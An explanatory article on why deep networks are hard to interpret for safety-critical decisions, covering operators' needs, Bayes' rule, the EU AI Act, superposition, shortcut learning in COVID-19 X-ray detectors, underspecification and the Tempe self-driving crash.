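# The limits of interpreting deep learning, and Bayesian and other readable models for safety-critical decisions

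## Operators, interpretable models and Bayes' rule

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. It matters most in safety-critical decisions, where an error can kill, injure or cause severe damage, such as whether to operate on a patient, shut down a plant or brake a vehicle. Many of the most capable models are deep networks, and nobody, including the people who build them, can follow their workings in any detail. Some researchers build tools to explain deep networks. Others would rather replace the networks, at least for safety-critical decisions, with models that a person can read. Bayesian models, which calculate explicitly with probabilities, are one candidate.

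### What an operator needs to know

An operator is the person who must act on, override or ignore a system's output while the system is in use. A nurse who hears a sepsis alarm and a controller in a power station are both operators. Operators have to decide about a particular case, usually with little time, and they cannot change the model.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme in 2017 with the operator in mind. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) list the questions such a user has: why the system did that and not something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. One of their examples is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and must decide how to use it in later missions. For a safety-critical decision, these questions reduce to why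 the system produced this output, when to distrust it, and what would change the output.

Operators often know something that the model does not, yet people tend to forget to ask what would change the model's output. A nurse who can see that a blood-pressure cuff has slipped should discount an alarm based mainly on that reading, but can do so only by knowing what the alarm is based on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the real case of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know it is missing.

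Other people need different things from the same system. A developer looks for faults across thousands of cases and can take weeks to repair them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The large gains came from reading the models' results to find and correct errors in the data. An accident investigator needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs. A regulator has to judge the system before it hurts anyone, and so wants evidence about error rates and known limits that an outsider can check. A complete log of a network's internal values might let an investigator replay a failure exactly, but it would not help the nurse.

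*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences to argue that an answer to a "why" question should be contrastive (why this rather than that) and selective (a few causes, not all of them), and that the person asking should be able to ask follow-up questions.

### How a deep network comes about

A deep network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as changing negative totals to zero. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan. Each layer feeds the next, and the last one produces the output, which might be one number for each possible diagnosis.

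The weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over many examples. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a tumour. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

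### Interpretable models, explanations and faithfulness

An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow from input to output. A bedside score that gives two points for age over 75 and one for a fast pulse is interpretable because a nurse can add up the points. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. A common kind for images is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that would most affect the output if they changed.

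A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed. An explanation can agree with the model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions, and would falsely explain them by saying that people are predicted to be arrested because they are black.

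Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. This proves only that an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, and an incomplete statement can still be true. For example, "the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime" is true of COMPAS and very useful to a judge. Her practical worry still holds, though. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, an operator with one case in front of them cannot tell whether it is in the other 10%.

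The scope of an explanation also matters. A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes the global kind as explaining how a trained model makes its predictions and which of its parts influence them most. The operator's "why this output?" is a local question, while "when should I distrust it?" is at least partly global. Even many answers to the first question do not answer the second. *Explaining Explanations in AI* concludes that most of the methods then available would at best be locally reliable and globally misleading.

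### Several meanings of "interpretable"

The definition above uses the word "follow" for what a person can do with a computation, but that word can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that those who did define it meant different things. He distinguished three kinds of transparency.

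Simulatability is the strictest standard for an interpretable model. A model meets it if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but the limits of human patience and memory restrict how much people can disagree about it.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own meaning. For example, a branch in a decision tree might read "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, mostly qualifies, according to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, because each curve can be inspected separately. Lipton warns against taking such meanings at face value. In a simple weighted sum that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive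 or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a reader who takes that weight as the effect of the vaccine will be misled.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a single solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. This kind of transparency interests developers and regulators but is almost no help to an operator.

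Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a long enough rule list or deep enough tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He also points out that people have none of these three kinds of transparency. A surgeon who explains a decision is giving a post-hoc explanation, and the process that explains the decision may differ from the one that made it. Lipton recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable say in which sense, and then show that it is.

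The advice has had limited effect. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept and sorts its models by Lipton's three kinds. It also limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, which implies that the type of model alone does little to determine whether it is interpretable.

Lipton distinguishes between understanding a whole model and following a single decision, which matters for operators. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single case passes through only ten. The operator can read those ten, so the tree is simulatable for that decision. A regulator who wants to know what the tree will do in general has to understand all the branches, so the same tree can be interpretable to the operator but not to the regulator.

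### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a person how far to change their mind when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the odds on it are 1 to 99. Write $H$ for the hypothesis and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which are the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

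Suppose an invented disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it comes out positive in 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/9, or 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. This is much lower than most people expect. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, but so do 891 of the 9,900 who don't have it, so most positive results come from people without the disease.

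In a specialist clinic where 30% of the patients have the disease, the same test has the same likelihood ratio, but the prior odds are 3 to 7. The posterior odds are therefore 30 to 7, and a patient who tests positive has an 81% probability of having the disease. An operator who uses the 9% figure in the clinic, or the 81% figure in the earlier setting, will treat the wrong people.

### A probability, an uncertainty and an explanation

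Vendors and researchers often present a probability as if it were also a measure of uncertainty or an explanation. The test shows how the three differ.

The 9% probability is well calibrated if, among many people with a positive result, about 9 in 100 turn out to have the disease. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

The patient's 9% probability of disease is uncertain because it depends on an estimated false-positive rate. Suppose that rate came from a trial on just 100 healthy volunteers, 9 of whom tested positive. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 16%, which would put the probability of disease anywhere from about 15% down to 5%. A trial on 10,000 volunteers would narrow that range a great deal, though the estimate might stay at 9%. A measure of uncertainty shows the operator how much the probability might change with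 better data.

The disease is rare, so false alarms from healthy people outnumber true alarms from sick people. This explains the answer, which neither figure does. It also lets the operator see that a second, independent test would change the answer, as would learning that the patient comes from a high-risk group.

All three are available here because the calculation has one step and every number in it has a name. Gunning and Aha illustrate the usual situation with a picture classifier that outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The user gets no reasons for that number and no indication of how reliable it is. They contrast this with a future system that would also report that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. Those reasons would be faithful only if the network had actually used them to classify the picture.

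### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who puts a system on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. (The Act has its own, commercial meaning of "operator", which covers both. The operator in the sense used here appears in it as a natural person who has the task of oversight.)

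*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. Where relevant, they must also describe how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs, which an accident investigator will ask for. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain an output, but only "where applicable", a qualification that the Act does not attach to accuracy.

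*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, covers human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output too readily. The Act does not settle how people actually respond to explanations, which is a question for experiments. Oversight is aimed in particular at the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

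Neither article requires an interpretable model. Article 14 refers to interpreting outputs with the "available" tools and methods, so the duty seems weaker where good tools do not exist. A provider of a deep network could plausibly comply by supplying tested error rates, clear warnings and a stop button.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 2026, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Most of the standards are still missing. European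 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

A further delay would nevertheless need a new law because, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards. The same note describes a rule that may matter more to operators than the dates. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate provision for systems meant for public authorities. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic network in the spring of 2028 could use it for years without either article applying to it.

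## Why a trained deep network is hard to read

A developer with a deep network can print every weight and record what every unit computes for any input. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that few fast-moving sciences have such good access to the thing they study. But the developer has no explanation of what the numbers mean. Working that out after training is hard because of several separate problems, and solving one would leave the others in place.

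### Nobody chose the weights

In ordinary software, a programmer who needs a patient's heart rate creates a variable, names it "heart_rate" and writes a line that compares it with 120. Someone investigating a failure ten years later can find that line. In a deep network, training sets the value of each weight, and the only recorded reason for that value is that the whole network made fewer errors with it. Investigators can't look up a weight's purpose in a design document or ask the developers, because the developers never decided what the weight should do.

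A single weight also means very little by itself. Lipton's flu example showed this for a single weighted sum. In a deep network, a weight's effect also depends on the weights in the layers before and after it. All the numbers in a layer can even change without affecting the network's output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. If someone applies a reversible linear transformation to all the lists and undoes it in the weights that follow, the model still produces the same outputs.

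Size makes all this worse. Reading a billion weights at one per second, without stopping, would take almost 32 years. But size is not the root of the problem, since researchers have trouble agreeing on what a network with just 18 connections is doing, as a later example will show.

### Units that respond to several things

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents and uses, such as a curved edge in a picture. Networks would be much easier to read if each unit stood for one feature, because someone could label the units and then read each weight as the effect of one feature on another. Some networks partly work this way. Elhage and colleagues report that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to features such as curves. Such units seem to be rare in large language models, where a typical unit responds to several things with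 no obvious connection.

The usual explanation is that features are directions. The outputs of a layer's units form a list of numbers, which can be treated as the position of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. When a feature is present, the point moves in that feature's direction, and it moves further when the feature is stronger. Most directions involve many units, so a feature is usually spread over many units and a unit usually takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread concepts over many units back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. They also list features that do not fit a single direction. Treating features as directions is an approximation that works well in some places and badly in others.

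Superposition is a worse problem than the spreading of features across units. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. If there were only as many directions as units, all at right angles, someone who knew the directions could separate the features exactly. Earlier papers had speculated about superposition, and mathematicians had long studied a closely related problem called compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues, the standard source for the idea, produced superposition in networks small enough to analyse fully.

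### Three features in two units

Suppose a network reads chest X-rays and has to keep track of a rib fracture, a pacemaker and a nodule on the lung, in a layer with only two units. (The X-rays are invented, but the geometry comes from Elhage and colleagues.) The network could give the fracture and the pacemaker a unit each and ignore nodules. Or it could give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Each direction is a pair of numbers, one for each unit:

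$$\text{fracture} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{pacemaker} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad \text{nodule} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the values of the units. The next layer reads the feature back by taking the dot product of those values with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. It then sets any negative result to zero.

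If the image shows only a fracture, the units have the values (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives readings of 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three features exactly from two units.

If the image shows a fracture and a pacemaker, the two directions add up to $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The dot products are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two nonzero readings are for the right features, but at half strength, and a half-strength fracture on its own would also give a fracture reading of 0.5. If all three features are present, the directions cancel, the units hold (0, 0), and the readings are the same as for a clear image.

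This design causes few errors if fractures, pacemakers and nodules rarely appear together. Suppose each appears in 1% of images, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide in about 3 images out of 10,000, whereas ignoring nodules would cause an error in 100 out of 10,000. Training reduces average error, so it favours the overlapping directions. If each feature appeared in half of all images, the overlap would cause errors in half of them, and it would be better to represent only two features, without overlap. For three equally important and equally rare features, Elhage and colleagues conclude that the equilateral triangle is the best arrangement.

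Without the step that sets negatives to zero, a lone fracture would always produce false readings of −0.5 for the other two features. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network, which has no such step, never benefits from storing more features than it has units.

The first unit's value is 1 for a fracture alone, −0.5 for a pacemaker or a nodule alone, and 0.5 for a fracture with either of the others. Someone who inspects the units one at a time will find no label that fits this one, even though the features are ordinary.

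### From two units to billions of weights

Elhage and colleagues also studied arrangements learned through training. Their small networks had to store five features of unequal importance in two units. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

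A layer with $n$ units has only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how many features a layer holds.

Networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. Each unit served only one feature when features were common, and many when they were very rare. At intermediate levels of rarity, many units had one main feature with a large weight and some minor ones with small weights. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit most strongly would give it a neat label that was wrong for its weaker responses. Researchers had already found units like this in language models.

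If large networks work the same way, each of their billions of weights connects two units that both carry parts of many features, so hardly any weight expresses a relation between one feature and another. Elhage and colleagues argue that weights generally make sense only when one knows which features they connect. They also point out that a list of all of a network's features would greatly help anyone trying to show that the network will never behave in a certain way. When a network uses superposition, researchers can't make that list by going through the units and have to search for the directions that represent features, for example with sparse autoencoders.

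Real networks may fail when rare features coincide, as in the X-ray example, but toy networks cannot establish that they will. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite 2024 work that found units can respond to several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. If that is common, adding units would not make networks readable.

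In the toy networks, penalizing unit activity during training removes superposition but increases the error. Elhage and colleagues expect that large networks would lose a lot of performance if developers trained them the same way. Superposition makes a network harder to read, but it probably also makes the network more accurate for its size.

### More than one account of the same network

Even if a researcher finds a readable account of how a network works, another researcher may find a different one that fits just as well.

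In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on the "exclusive or" function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network had two layers of three units between its inputs and its output, with 18 connections in total. One way to compute this function is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0. The researchers wanted to know whether their field's tests would identify a single method as the one the network used.

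They listed every part of the network that could compute the function by itself, called a circuit, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as simple logical steps consistent with the values of its units, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interference exactly as the algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

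As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the problem. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary unit count as separate circuits, and a network with spare capacity may do the same job in two ways at once. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because both passed a strict test in which researchers change the network's internal values and check the effects.

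Whether this matters depends on who is asking. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that any account is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. An operator could accept that, as long as the rival accounts agree about the case at hand. We can check every case when a network has two on-or-off inputs, because there are only four. We can't check every possible X-ray, so accounts that agree on all the tested images may disagree on the next one. An accident investigator has a bigger problem, because they need to know which process actually took place.

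Networks with the same accuracy can also work differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 network variants of each algorithm, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. A buyer could not tell from accuracy alone whether a network sorts or counts. Sun and Toneva built the algorithms into the networks by hand, so their study shows only that such differences are possible.

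Trained networks provide better evidence. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, a language model should predict "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while the Pythia family of open models uses another. Sun and Toneva confirmed the split with a similarity score that averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. The high scores within families suggest that a researcher could learn how a large Pythia model does the task by studying a much smaller one. In the wider literature, Barez and colleagues likewise see similar computational patterns recur across models, but find only fragile evidence that separately trained networks arrive at the same internal representations.

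### Exact questions with expensive answers

Some questions about a network, such as the operator's question about what would change the output, have a single correct answer that requires no interpretation. But the answer may take too long to compute.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model on such questions. All the inputs and outputs are yes or no. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network is a deep network of the basic kind described earlier.

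Take an invented sepsis alarm that works from a list of yes-or-no findings. The four questions are:

- **Minimum change.** What is the smallest number of findings that would have to be different for the alarm to stay silent?
- **Checking a reason.** Do fever and low blood pressure guarantee the alarm, whatever the other findings are?
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of this patient's findings that guarantees the alarm?
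- **Counting.** If the patient has a fever, how many combinations of the other findings would set off the alarm?

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

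"Fast" means that computing time grows polynomially with the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but ruling out all counterexamples can take exponentially long. On standard assumptions, $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer means ruling out counterexamples. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and most theorists believe they are harder than all the others in the table.

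The questions are easier to answer for the linear model because each finding raises or lowers its total by a fixed amount. One can therefore find the minimum change by reversing findings in order of how strongly they support the output. In a multilayer network, changing one finding can reverse the effect of another, so no such order exists. Barceló and colleagues prove that these networks can represent any logical formula, so a method that always answered the questions quickly for networks would also solve notoriously hard problems about formulas. With 40 findings left open, checking a reason by brute force requires trying more than a trillion combinations, and each additional open finding doubles that number.

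Counting is hard for linear models too, but it becomes fast if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in a bedside point score, and a good approximation is fast for any weights. On standard assumptions, neither is true of multilayer networks. Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the minimum-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

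Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and the table shows why they are cautious. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find for a decision tree than for a linear model. Yet anyone can read a sufficient reason, if not always the smallest, off a tree by following the patient's path. The results measure how hard these tasks are for a computer, not for a person. A linear model with 10,000 inputs does well in the table, but no nurse could add up its terms by hand. This kind of hardness does not favour Bayesian networks either, since exact calculation in them is also intractable in the worst case.

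All four questions are about single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall logic, again for trees, linear models and neural networks.

### The case for lawful structure

Simon and colleagues agree that the understanding of deep networks is still primitive, but they expect that to change. They think the obstacle is complexity, but that complex systems often obey simple laws. For example, Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, even though nobody can follow every molecule.

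Researchers have found some impressive regularities in deep learning. Within one family of networks, the error on new data falls predictably, following a power law, as the developer increases computing power, data or network size. Training also affects sharpness, meaning how sharply the error changes as the weights change. If every training step uses all the data, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the step size, then hovers there. Above that value the steps tend to overshoot by more and more, which largely explains the plateau.

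Trained networks also have internal order. Late in a classifier's training, the examples of each class cluster tightly around their average in the last hidden layer, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, as in the X-ray example.

This is a serious reply to the complexity results, which are about the worst case. The hard networks in those proofs encode awkward logical formulas, and training on real data may never produce anything like them. Simon and colleagues want to predict the average case accurately, and a network can be easy to predict on average even if its whole class is intractable.

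Their laws describe aggregates, however. A scaling law can predict how often a network will be wrong on data like its training data, but not which patients it will be wrong about, just as Boyle's law cannot predict where a particular molecule will go. Simon and colleagues accept this, saying that the theory should not try to describe everything and will sacrifice detail for insight. Many of the laws are also unexplained. For example, nobody can yet reliably calculate from first principles how steep the scaling curve of a realistic network will be.

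A mature theory of this kind would probably help developers, and perhaps regulators, because both deal with systems as a whole. It would leave out the detail that an operator with one patient needs. Simon and colleagues expect that detail to come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what particular networks compute internally. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own theory to physics.

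## How hidden rules lead to unexpected behaviour

A deep network can work by a rule that nobody intended or has read. Such a rule is often a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. The developer tests the network on cases held back from the same data, where the shortcut also works, so the score is high. After release, the network receives different data, perhaps from a new hospital or another make of scanner. This change, called distribution shift, can suddenly make the shortcut useless. The outputs look the same as before, so the operator gets no sign that anything has changed.

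The test is the weak step because it measures average accuracy on data like the training data and does not check how the model gets its answers (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). One of the paper's examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was excellent evidence of cancer in the training pictures. But the network is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so the ink will not be there yet when they use it.

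### The COVID-19 X-ray detectors

In the first year of the pandemic, many research groups reported deep networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to find out what the networks were responding to.

Their first dataset was built in the usual way, by combining 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital with a public collection of 408 images from journal articles and websites. Every COVID-19 case came from the public collection, so any difference between the two sources, medical or not, also separated the COVID-19 cases from nearly all the others. The second dataset, which looked safer, combined 96,270 X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals in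 the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network rates a random COVID-19 image above a random image without COVID-19. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Networks trained on the first dataset scored 0.992 on unseen images from that dataset and 0.76 on images from the second, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the second dataset, from Valencia, fell from 0.995 on its unseen images to 0.70 on images from the first.

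Editing images gave the clearest evidence of what the networks had relied on. X-rays usually carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and the style of the markers differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and an image of a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's odds of the disease rose from about one to a million to roughly even, although nothing in the lungs had changed. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds several hundredfold.

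DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether the drop had a more innocent explanation. Journals may choose X-rays that show the disease clearly, whereas many patients in Valencia had tested positive in a laboratory but their X-rays may have shown little. The drop remained even when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Testing at another hospital is the standard check for shortcuts, and it revealed them in these networks. It can still miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so even the score of 0.76 partly reflected a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

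An earlier study of pneumonia, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), shows how much a network can gain by recognising the hospital. Networks trained on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on a mixed test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each system's patients separately. A model that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861 on the mixed set. In two of the study's five comparisons, however, the score at an outside hospital was not significantly worse, so distribution shift does not always harm performance.

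More recent work looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that detect particular shortcuts, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can separate COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts, because the method can find only the ones that someone has thought of and built a detector for.

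Shortcuts have remained a problem since the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites them as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models. It adds that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. The paper contributes free software that checks large X-ray collections and selects images for a person to review.

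### Equal scores, different rules

Training rewarded the network for using surgical ink because the ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. If all failures were structural, two networks trained in the same way should have the same defects.

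"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports that networks with equally good test scores often behave very differently in use, and attributes this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on the test. Nothing in the procedure then favours the model with the right rule.

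A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose an invented detector looks for a shadow on the lung and for a certain style of marker, and gives each a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{shadow} + w_2 \times \text{marker}$$

In the training hospital, every patient with the disease has both the shadow and the marker, and nobody else has either. The score should be 1 for patients with the disease, and any two weights that add up to 1 give this score. Since the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8.

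The two versions differ only in the random numbers they started from, and both are perfect on any test from the same hospital. The alarm sounds when the score is above 0.5. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, a patient with the shadow scores 0.7 on one version, which sounds the alarm, and 0.2 on the other, which misses the disease.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-scale deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained each kind of model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates the starting weights. The resulting models had equivalent scores on the ordinary test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an average score on similar data does not measure. A stress test may compare accuracy across groups of patients,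 measure accuracy on images from a different instrument, or change one detail of an input, for example by exchanging the markers on two X-rays, to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. In all four areas, the models performed differently from one another on the stress tests.

The COVID-19 detectors raised a similar difficulty. DeGrave said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research groups published instructions for building their detectors instead of the trained networks. Because training involves randomness, he said, one set of instructions could produce a range of models, and his team ended up auditing hundreds.

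A hospital can therefore learn little about one copy of a network from stress tests on another. If the vendor retrains the network, the hospital should probably repeat the tests, even if the reported accuracy is the same. However, D'Amour and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards the right rule need not lower its ordinary score. In the two-weight example, weights of 1 and 0 fit the training data as well as any others.

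### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had computed in the seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence, in which all the labels after the first came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

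| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
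| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's path |

The labels came from object-classification software, which developers usually build with trained networks. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The record lists each label but not the reason for it, so this part of the failure remains unexplained.

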